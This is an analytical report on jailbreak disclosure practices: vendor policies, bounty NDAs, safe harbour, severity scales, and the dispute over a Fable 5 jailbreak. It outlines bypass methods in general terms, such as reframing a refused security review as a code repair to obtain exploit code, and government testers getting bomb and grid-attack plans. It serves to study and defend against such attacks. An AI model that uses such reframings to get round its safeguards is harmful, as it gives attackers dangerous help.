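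If a developer ignores a finder's report, the finder can still take it to CERT/CC, which has handled jailbreaks before. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that researchers at several American universities released in July 2026 and that feeds into CERT/CC's process. Neither can force a developer to respond.

### A survey of 264 AI vendors

Exclusions of this kind are common across the industry. The most systematic survey of them is *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). Piao, Li and Woods identified 264 vendors from product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm, counting each company once. They then looked for disclosure policies on bounty platforms, on the companies' websites, through search engines and in the contact files that some websites publish for security researchers.

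Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 vendors (36%). The other 168 had a policy of some kind, but only 48 vendors (18%) explicitly mentioned AI problems. The researchers split what those 48 had written about AI into 422 passages and sorted them by content. To check the sorting, two of the researchers independently coded the same 100 passages. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

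The policies usually accepted AI problems that resemble ordinary security flaws. The share that treated a problem as in scope was 90% for extracting a copy of a model and 71% for prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker takes over someone else's AI system. It was 45% for harmful outputs and 27% for jailbreaks. Since only 48 of the 264 vendors discussed AI at all, 27% is at most about 13 companies.

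The 36% figure is less informative about the most capable models. Many of the vendors sell data science platforms, a category in which 68% had no channel, and a jailbreak of such a product may do little harm. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI problems. A finder with a dangerous jailbreak will therefore usually find a disclosure policy, but one that excludes jailbreaks.

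Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents, linking 320 incidents to vendors whose policies mention AI. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, whereas the vendors concentrated on technical flaws. The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch, because journalists and users report the incidents and can see an offensive answer much more easily than a stolen model. Still, it suggests that a lack of incidents involving harmful content is not why the vendors exclude jailbreaks.

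### How a bounty contract differs from an embargo

An embargo ends on a set date or when the vendor releases a patch. Under a bounty contract like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, the finder gets access and a chance of payment in exchange for keeping quiet until the company consents to publication, which may never happen.

Software bounties vary in this respect too:

- Under Apple's *Terms and Conditions*, a finder who wants a reward must tell nobody else until Apple has released an update and published an advisory. This works like an embargo.
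- ThreatDown, a security software company, forbids finders ever to share working exploit code unless it publishes the code itself or the law requires it. They may discuss the flaw and show what the exploit does.
- JPMorgan Chase requires its prior written consent before a finder discloses anything about a submission.

So AI developers did not invent indefinite secrecy. They chose one of the stricter versions of a practice that already existed in software.

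A finder who has signed an indefinite NDA can no longer threaten to publish, so the developer is under less pressure to act. Schneier thinks CVD works only because of that threat. An AI developer may still act quickly for other reasons, either because adjusting a classifier takes little work or because it worries about misuse.

If a company rejects a report, Project Zero publishes the flaw at once, but a bounty participant whose report is rejected gets no money and, if the NDA covers all findings, still can't publish. OpenAI's agreement also covers communications, so a participant who thought the company had underrated a jailbreak could not show anyone the correspondence.

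The contract binds only the people who signed it, so it doesn't stop an attacker who has found the same jailbreak or a researcher who never applied.

### The case for secrecy, and the critics' reply

The developers have good reasons to want more secrecy than a software vendor needs. The proof that a jailbreak works may contain instructions for a weapon. Publishing even a "resolved" jailbreak may help attackers write a reworded version or attack another company's model. Users of a hosted model gain little from publication because they have no patch to install.

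An NDA also makes some tests possible. Anthropic let participants attack a classifier system it had not yet released and promised them detailed instructions and feedback. A company might share much less with testers who could publish everything the following month.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it could cause serious harm. They object to how much the agreements cover and how long they last, because they think these terms protect the companies' reputations more than the public. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also add exceptions so that finders can tell governments and other affected developers, and in the longer term they want an independent clearinghouse for reports.

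Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why a finder would accept a non-disclosure agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", with no guarantee of payment. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5 illustrate her point, since every participant signed the agreement but only the first complete success earned the full $25,000. Her objection is weaker when the tester gets access to an unreleased system, as in Anthropic's May 2025 round.

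Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite legal scholarship on software bounties, which found that the spread of NDAs had begun to erode the norms of coordinated disclosure. Under those norms, a finder could publish after a few months and meanwhile warn others who were affected. If companies pay only people who give this up, silence becomes a normal condition of reporting a flaw properly.

Strict terms could even lead to more careless publication. Many jailbreakers already post their findings on X, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and users of the forum Hacker News criticised the NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. One wrote that they were very interested in the subject but that the agreement was a lot to ask. Forum comments don't show how many capable testers stay away, and some of the commenters might never have found anything. But when a capable tester refuses to sign and publishes instead,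 the developer gets no private report and attackers get the method the day it is published.

On balance, the narrower NDA that critics propose seems better than current ones. It would still keep confidential nearly everything an attacker could use directly. Even a general description of a jailbreak can reveal something useful to an attacker, so the developer might reasonably ask to review it before publication, as long as the developer can't withhold approval indefinitely.

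### Anthropic as finder and as vendor

When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, it sets the disclosure deadline, soon to be 30 or 45 days, and can publish without the vendor's consent. Participants in its CBRN bounty may not publish a jailbreak even after Anthropic has resolved it. Differences between software flaws and jailbreaks explain part of this contrast.

Anthropic might withhold a working jailbreak prompt for much longer than 45 days because variants may still work after the fix and the potential victims have no update to install.

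The terms don't explain why a participant may not say that the jailbreak existed, which model it affected or how long the fix took. Those facts would be of little use to an attacker, and they would help customers and governments judge how well the safeguards hold up. Applying the rule to "resolved" jailbreaks also creates a tension. If Anthropic has really resolved one, publishing it should do little harm on Anthropic's own models, but if variants still work, outsiders have more reason to want to know.

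A defender of Anthropic could reply that bounty participants volunteered and may get paid, whereas vendors never invited Anthropic to look for flaws or asked it to sign anything. This is a fair point about consent, and a researcher who dislikes the terms can refuse them. But the public wasn't asked, and a researcher's consent does not make the terms good for the public.

The same contrast appears in ordinary software, where the special features of jailbreaks don't apply. Anthropic runs a public bug bounty for flaws in its own code and infrastructure, and its policy supports finders' right to publish. But Anthropic asks them to disclose nothing, including the flaw's existence, until it gives written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. A vendor that reported a flaw to Anthropic under this policy would have to wait for permission, while Anthropic would give the same vendor 30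 or 45 days. Anthropic isn't unusual here, since many software companies have similar terms and finders usually set the deadlines. But its deadlines for other vendors show that it sees the danger of letting the vendor choose the date.

Anthropic could remove much of the inconsistency by applying a rule like ThreatDown's to its CBRN bounty. Prompts and answers would stay secret indefinitely, and everything else could be published after a fixed period. Anthropic's cyber programme already goes further.

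### Safe harbour

A finder who signs nothing may still be taking a legal risk, because discovering a jailbreak requires asking a model for help that the developer's usage policy forbids. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the vendor policies that mention AI and in 18% of those that don't.

That 67% is only partly reassuring, because a safe harbour normally covers only research that follows the policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that it may not clearly apply to jailbreaks if the policy excludes them. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, promises no legal action against people who, in Anthropic's sole judgement, make a good-faith effort to research and disclose vulnerabilities in accordance with the policy. But it excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of models while inviting jailbreak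 reports by email, so researchers who send such reports can't be sure that the promise applies.

Under the same policy, finders should exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. That is easy with a browser bug, but proving that a jailbreak is universal takes many harmful requests, and the researcher has to guess how many Anthropic would consider necessary. The promise covers only legal action and does not mention account bans. A ban is probably more likely than legal action for someone whose requests look like an attempt to build a weapon, and it would end the research.

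Other developers' terms create similar doubts. Cohen and Sherrets warn in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that broad readings of bans on "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection can deter researchers from looking for serious flaws. Even a generous promise from one company would not bind a prosecutor or another company whose model has the same weakness.

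For that reason HackerOne also wants the law changed. It has supported a copyright exemption for good-faith AI research and has urged the US Department of Justice to extend its protections for security researchers to people who test AI. HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) made a similar request to the British government in February. HackerOne sells disclosure programmes and would profit from more testing, but its argument doesn't depend on that. A researcher at a university or a small non-profit may well decide that an uncertain legal risk isn't worth taking for an unpaid report.

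### Britain's principles for bypass programmes

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, considered how a developer should run programmes of this kind. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* presents the work as a test of how far cybersecurity methods apply to AI safeguards. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the work started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for software and drew on the institute's experience of judging a large public competition to attack AI agents. The work distinguishes "safeguard bypass bounty programmes", which pay finders, from "safeguard bypass disclosure programmes", which accept reports without paying for them.

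The two bodies advise developers to put mature security and disclosure processes in place first, since otherwise nobody may handle the reports properly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes three further principles:

- The programme should have a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what counts as success.
- The developer should review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before it opens the programme.
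- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

OpenAI's fixed set of questions gives participants a fairly clear target, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that researchers can't see how the company grades their answers. Google's thumbs-down button falls short of the third principle, because the user can't track the report or explain how to reproduce the problem.

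The NCSC and the institute welcomed the bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic but warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left several questions to further research, including how public such programmes should be and what finders need in return. Infosecurity Magazine lists another open question, how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used. The toolkit they started from advises companies not to make finders of software flaws sign NDAs, but the magazine mentions no equivalent advice for jailbreaks.

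## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 model went offline for nearly three weeks because of a disagreement about the severity of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. US officials considered the jailbreak a threat to national security, Anthropic considered it minor, and they had no common scale for comparing their judgements. Anthropic and several partners have since drafted a shared scale.

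### The launch and the first jailbreak claims

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was open to everyone. When its classifiers block a request about hacking or weapons, an older, less capable model answers instead.

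Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had got past these safeguards, and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information from public sources. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had got around the model's own refusals but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. Schneier (2026) nevertheless wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks had failed within days.

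The dispute is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Elsewhere it uses the word for any unusual prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, including trained refusals. Pliny probably did have a jailbreak by the broader definition, though perhaps not a serious one.

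### Amazon's report and the suspension

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were also testing Fable 5. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It is unclear why they were testing the model, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it.

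*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. But the White House also heard about it within two days of the launch. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

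Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., mentioned a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using either model without government approval. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

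In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that the order did not explain their concern. The company said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and found that other public models could do everything the report showed. It also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release almost nothing new.

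### The government's reasons

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public explanation in a post on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks called this "a reasonable safety request" and said the administration had acted reluctantly (quoted in Reece, 2026).

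Sacks also argued that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. His point is reasonable, because Anthropic had told the public for months that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. It could expect officials to be alarmed when somebody got past those safeguards.

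An administration official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. Another source described a "lack of seriousness" at the company and said none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

Other reported reasons for the order had little to do with the jailbreak's severity. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group of using the same jailbreak, but Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had already lost some of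 the security agencies' trust by giving more organisations access to Mythos than the administration had approved. It was also in court with the Pentagon over a contract, although Sacks denied any connection. The jailbreak may therefore have prompted the order without being its only cause.

Officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, but no developer knows how to build them. That same month, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt, as the security newsletter Resilient Cyber notes in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026).

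### What Moussouris and Anthropic concluded

Before the order, Anthropic had sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and runs Luta Security. The company published her assessment as *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The Amazon researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

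Moussouris does not consider this a bypass. Defenders need a model that can repair code, explain why the repair matters and check that it works, so in her view the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. The letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models.

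Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, and she signed the letter herself. But she told The Atlantic, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her, and her technical description largely matches the one Anthropic later published. Her conclusion still seems slightly too generous. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and finding flaws also helps attackers. Anthropic also lists exploit development among the things Fable 5 should block, so the one demonstration of an exploit was at least the kind of output the safeguards were supposed to prevent.

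Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

These results support Anthropic's claim that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could do. Known and planted flaws make a model's answers easy to check, but for the same reason they are unlikely to reveal an ability that other models lack. To rule out such an ability, someone would have to use the jailbreak on code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic states that the jailbreak exposed no such ability, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

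On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests, much as Moussouris had predicted.

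### Which steps of coordinated disclosure were missing

Amazon reportedly told Anthropic promptly, which is the usual first step. Normally Anthropic would then have reproduced the finding and discussed its severity with Amazon. Instead, officials became involved within two days of the launch and ordered a remedy a day later. Telling a government about a flaw isn't necessarily wrong, and Amazon may have been answering a government request. But the officials sent Anthropic no written report, and it had to guess which document had alarmed them.

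Anthropic also says it got only 90 minutes, whereas Project Zero gives vendors seven days to fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A hosted model can be taken offline the same day, which is rarely possible for software installed on people's computers, such as a browser. Immediate withdrawal might even be right for a very dangerous jailbreak, but the officials would still have needed some way to tell whether this was one.

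No neutral body determined how serious the jailbreak was before the order. CAISI had the skills to compare Fable 5 with weaker models, but its published role was in reviewing the safeguards before the models returned. The order also didn't cover the other companies whose models could produce the same results, although a coordinator handling a software flaw would normally look for other affected products.

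### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The idea comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Whoever grades a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

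| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and techniques |
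| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the method into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

The first and third axes involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on whether the answers help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the user has to be at prompting language models.

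The grader scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the grader stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level.

The grader may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software;
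- the developer has no way to block the jailbreak soon;
- the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another one.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sample ratings range from CJS-0, for a routine database attack of the sort found in common tutorials, to CJS-4, for a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack.

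### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, so the grader would have gone on to score the other axes. If the jailbreak worked only for this flaw, its breadth would have been zero, and the total might have been fairly modest. But the grader could then have raised the level, because Anthropic counts an unknown critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

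Now suppose somebody uses a jailbreak to get a present-day model to find Log4Shell. Every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing in both cases. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a level. That rule prevents the grader from going below the calculated score, but a new calculation can start from a different baseline.

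Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools makes sense for a single developer, since blocking what attackers can easily get elsewhere protects hardly anyone. It works less well for the industry as a whole. If several developers release models that can find very difficult flaws, and one model has weak safeguards, jailbreaks of the others become less severe on this scale. Each developer can then correctly say that jailbreaks of its model add little to what attackers can already do, even though attackers have much better tools than they did a year earlier. A government worried about the total danger might reasonably want a second baseline that doesn't change whenever another company releases a model.

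Amazon's jailbreak would presumably be rated CJS-0 based on Anthropic's test results. But the scale might not have settled the dispute, because Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about the very thing its first axis measures. Sacks thought the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's capabilities, while Anthropic thought it produced only what weaker models could. With a common scale, both sides would at least have known which test to run.

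The discoverability axis gives a jailbreak the lowest score if a trusted finder keeps it confidential and the highest once it is public. A finder who follows the rules therefore makes the jailbreak look less severe, and may get a slower response than one who posts it on X. Secrecy reduces the immediate danger, but the developer can't know whether an attacker has found the same method.

Other scales give quite different answers. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI, publishes a formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* that scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10:

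10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × danger)

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects for which the jailbreak works, and the last reflects how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works everywhere but produces only harmless answers scores 7. One that produces the most dangerous answers on every subject, but works on only one of 31 models and for one of five vendors, scores about 6.5. 0DIN gives a jailbreak more points for working on other companies' models. On the CJS scale, the capability gain falls if weaker models can give the same help, and the level may drop to zero. 0DIN's approach seems more useful for deciding whom to warn, and Anthropic's for deciding how worried to be about one model.

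### Should severity set the deadline?

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether deadlines for fixing flaws in ordinary software should depend on severity. Anthropic will soon give vendors less time to fix serious flaws, whereas Project Zero ignores severity because it doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Silvanovich adds that Project Zero reports only flaws of substantial severity, so it has less need to vary its deadlines than a finder who reports everything.

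Severity can still matter for the deadline even if Silvanovich is right about the likelihood of discovery. The expected harm from an unfixed flaw is roughly the chance that attackers know about it multiplied by the damage they could do. When the potential damage is greater, a faster fix prevents more expected harm, even if the chance stays the same. In the earlier simplified example of software deadlines, doubling users' losses cuts the best deadline from 60 days to 30.

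Her premise also looks weaker for jailbreaks, because attackers have more reason to search for one that gives them something no other tool can. A CJS level already includes discoverability, so a deadline based on it would partly reflect how easily attackers could obtain the method.

The bigger difficulty is that a software deadline both hurries the vendor and sets the day the details become public. For a severe jailbreak these purposes can conflict, because the developer should respond faster but the public may need to wait longer for a method that still works when slightly altered. Anthropic's argument therefore holds for how quickly a developer should act, and Silvanovich's for how long a secret is likely to last. It would be better to consider these questions separately than to derive one date from a total that combines danger with discoverability.

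For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately "upon confirmation of severity". It also plans to monitor its main reporting channels 24 hours a day. It gives no response times for lower levels, and even at the top level the promise takes effect only after somebody has agreed on the grade, which the Fable 5 dispute suggests could take a while. A sensible rule might set a default deadline, counted from the day of the report, that a high grade could shorten but a low grade could not extend. The finder and the developer could then argue about severity without delaying the deadline.

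Experience in software security is another reason not to rely too heavily on a severity score. According to Resilient Cyber, US federal agencies used to set their patching deadlines largely by CVSS, but the government's cybersecurity agency has replaced that system with one that also considers other factors, such as whether attackers are already using a flaw. Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak scores to have the same weakness, because a given jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls live computer systems than in a customer service chatbot.

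### When developers grade themselves

Anthropic judged Pliny's claims, chose the outside reviewer for Amazon's report, ran the comparison with weaker models and then drafted the scale. Each of these steps was reasonable, and the developer knows its safeguards best. But Anthropic also had a lot to lose from a high grade, because it had recently filed to sell shares to the public and its newest product was offline. The rule against lowering a level applies only after a jailbreak has been scored. A developer that wanted a low grade could get one on the first axis by choosing generous comparisons or testing only easy examples.

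The other parties had interests too. A finder gains attention, and sometimes money, from a high severity grade. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, and the administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months. So taking the decision away from the developer wouldn't be enough to make it impartial.

A public rubric is the easiest remedy, and the CJS draft already provides much of one. It lets outsiders see what the grader should consider and point out when the grader has misapplied an axis. But they can't check the grade unless the developer also publishes which models it used for comparison, how many attempts it made and how difficult the tasks were. Most of that would be of little use to an attacker.

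An appeal process would help when the finder and the developer still disagree about the grade. The CJS draft doesn't describe one, and a finder who has signed a strict non-disclosure agreement may not be able to disclose the dispute to anyone. An appeal could review only part of the grade. For example, a second team could repeat the capability test on harder tasks, which was the main thing missing from the published evidence on Amazon's jailbreak.

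Outside graders could do this work, but they would need access to the model and enough expertise to judge its answers. The newsletter Resilient Cyber recommends that an existing standards group maintain the scale, preferably OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project, but the argument is sound, since people would also distrust a software scale that only vendors controlled. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system in November, based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. This could prevent every company from having a different scale, but the companies would still control the scale that applies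 to them.

Government auditors have shown that outsiders can judge dangerous answers without the developers' help. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and got past the safeguards of all four with common techniques. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that two of the chatbots gave information for building and detonating a bomb, and two helped plan attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The auditors checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

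The auditors asked whether an attack plan would work, whereas the CJS scale measures how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. A workable plan copied from a public manual would pass the auditors' test but count as no capability gain on the CJS scale. Outside graders therefore need to agree on what to measure, as well as be independent, or they will add another verdict that can't be compared with the others.

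*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities, and that independent examiners work inside AI companies. The levels would apply to models and the safeguards they need, not to individual jailbreaks, but they could give the CJS scale the fixed baseline it lacks.

The body most likely to grade jailbreaks officially in the United States is a clearinghouse that the government began setting up under an executive order of 2 June 2026. Axios expected it to sort reports of jailbreaks and other threats to AI models, and Anthropic has promised to take part. Together with CAISI's testers, it could have given Amazon, Anthropic and the White House the same results within days. Developers and finders would probably trust its grades only if they could see the criteria, and the government's record on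 transparency is not encouraging. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

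## How soon someone else finds the same weakness

An embargo protects people only until somebody else finds the same flaw. The two main studies of how soon this happens in software, both from 2017, suggest that most flaws are not found again within a 90-day deadline. However, both studies predate AI models that search code for flaws. For jailbreaks, the best evidence is how much work it takes to find one, which varies enormously between models.

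### Two estimates for software

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of RAND studied 207 exploits that a private group had built for unpatched flaws, using data from 2002 to 2016. If the owner of such a collection discarded exploits for publicly known flaws once a year, others would have found and published 5.76% of the flaws in the collection in the median year. If the owner did this every 90 days, the median would be 0.87%. Over the whole 14 years, the figure was about 40%.

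*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher figure. It covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two parties had separately reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL sample had just 57 flaws and the project kept poor records of duplicates. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

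These figures are revised from the first version of the study, which had rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because Google's automated testing system had reported the same flaw several times. Herr and colleagues checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and kept only those reported by two different parties.

### Why the estimates differ

Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that one expert group, BUSBY, had already found, whereas Herr and colleagues measured how often any two reporters found the same flaw. BUSBY needed flaws it could turn into working exploits, and it may have looked where most people don't. Ablon and Bogart suggest that public researchers also use different methods, such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program junk data until it crashes.

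Less severe flaws seem to be rediscovered more often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of the most severe software flaws in its records had duplicates, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two severity tiers.

The studies also count rediscoveries differently. A BUSBY flaw counts as rediscovered only once it is public, which may be months after somebody else found it. Herr and colleagues use the date of the second private report, but they can see duplicates only until the patch comes out, because people rarely report a flaw after the vendor has fixed it. Neither study can detect an attacker who finds a flaw and keeps quiet, so both probably underestimate rediscovery.

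RAND's own data also point to a higher rate than 5.7%. Ablon and Bogart estimated the average life of an exploit at 6.9 years, using the 127 exploits whose discovery dates and status they knew. At a constant rate of loss, that means about 13.5% of exploits are lost each year, which is close to what Herr and colleagues found. The 5.7% is probably lower because it is a median and because it was calculated from a collection that included exploits of uncertain status and others that routine code changes had disabled. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, said that even 6.9 years was far too long and put the average shelf life nearer one year.

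The figures from Herr and colleagues seem more useful for setting an embargo, since they come from flaws reported to vendors. RAND's figures are a better guide to how long skilled attackers can keep a flaw to themselves.

### The oss-security debate about AI-found flaws

In April 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) started a debate among open-source maintainers on the oss-security mailing list about whether embargoes still make sense for flaws that researchers find with large language models (LLMs). Stanley coordinates security reports for several large projects, and people using LLMs were flooding those projects with reports. One worry was that AI companies train on their users' prompts, so a model might later reveal a flaw to someone else. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could easily repeat an LLM's discovery, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws.

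Bachmeyer (2026) agreed and thought parallel discovery was the biggest risk. If an LLM finds a flaw for an honest researcher, it will probably find it for an attacker who asks a similar question, so maintainers should treat the flaw as already public. Herr and colleagues used similar reasoning in the 2017 data. They counted it as rediscovery when two parties found the same flaw with the same testing tool, because attackers can also get a widely available tool.

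Dahlman (2026) objected that how soon someone else finds the same flaw depends on what the search cost. A small open model running on a desktop computer might find one flaw, while Anthropic might spend tens of thousands of dollars to find another. Only the first search is easy for a stranger to repeat. Dahlman also doubted that dropping embargoes would produce patches any faster, since public reports would interrupt maintainers more often and slow them down.

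The worry about training data seems less serious. Dahlman noted that the mailing lists allow embargoes of at most 14 days, while colleagues told Stanley that new data took about six months to reach a public model. But Stanley also had practical reasons for opening reports at once: managing so many in private was causing accidental leaks, more people could help with public reports, and many developers no longer wanted to write patches without an LLM. Stanley eventually decided to keep using embargoes, but only where necessary.

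Dahlman's point about cost is the most convincing one in the exchange, although nobody had figures for how often two people's models find the same flaw. Anthropic and Google are both shortening their disclosure deadlines, and Anthropic no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. Rediscovery has probably become faster, since many people now use similar models on the same code, but nobody knows yet how much faster.

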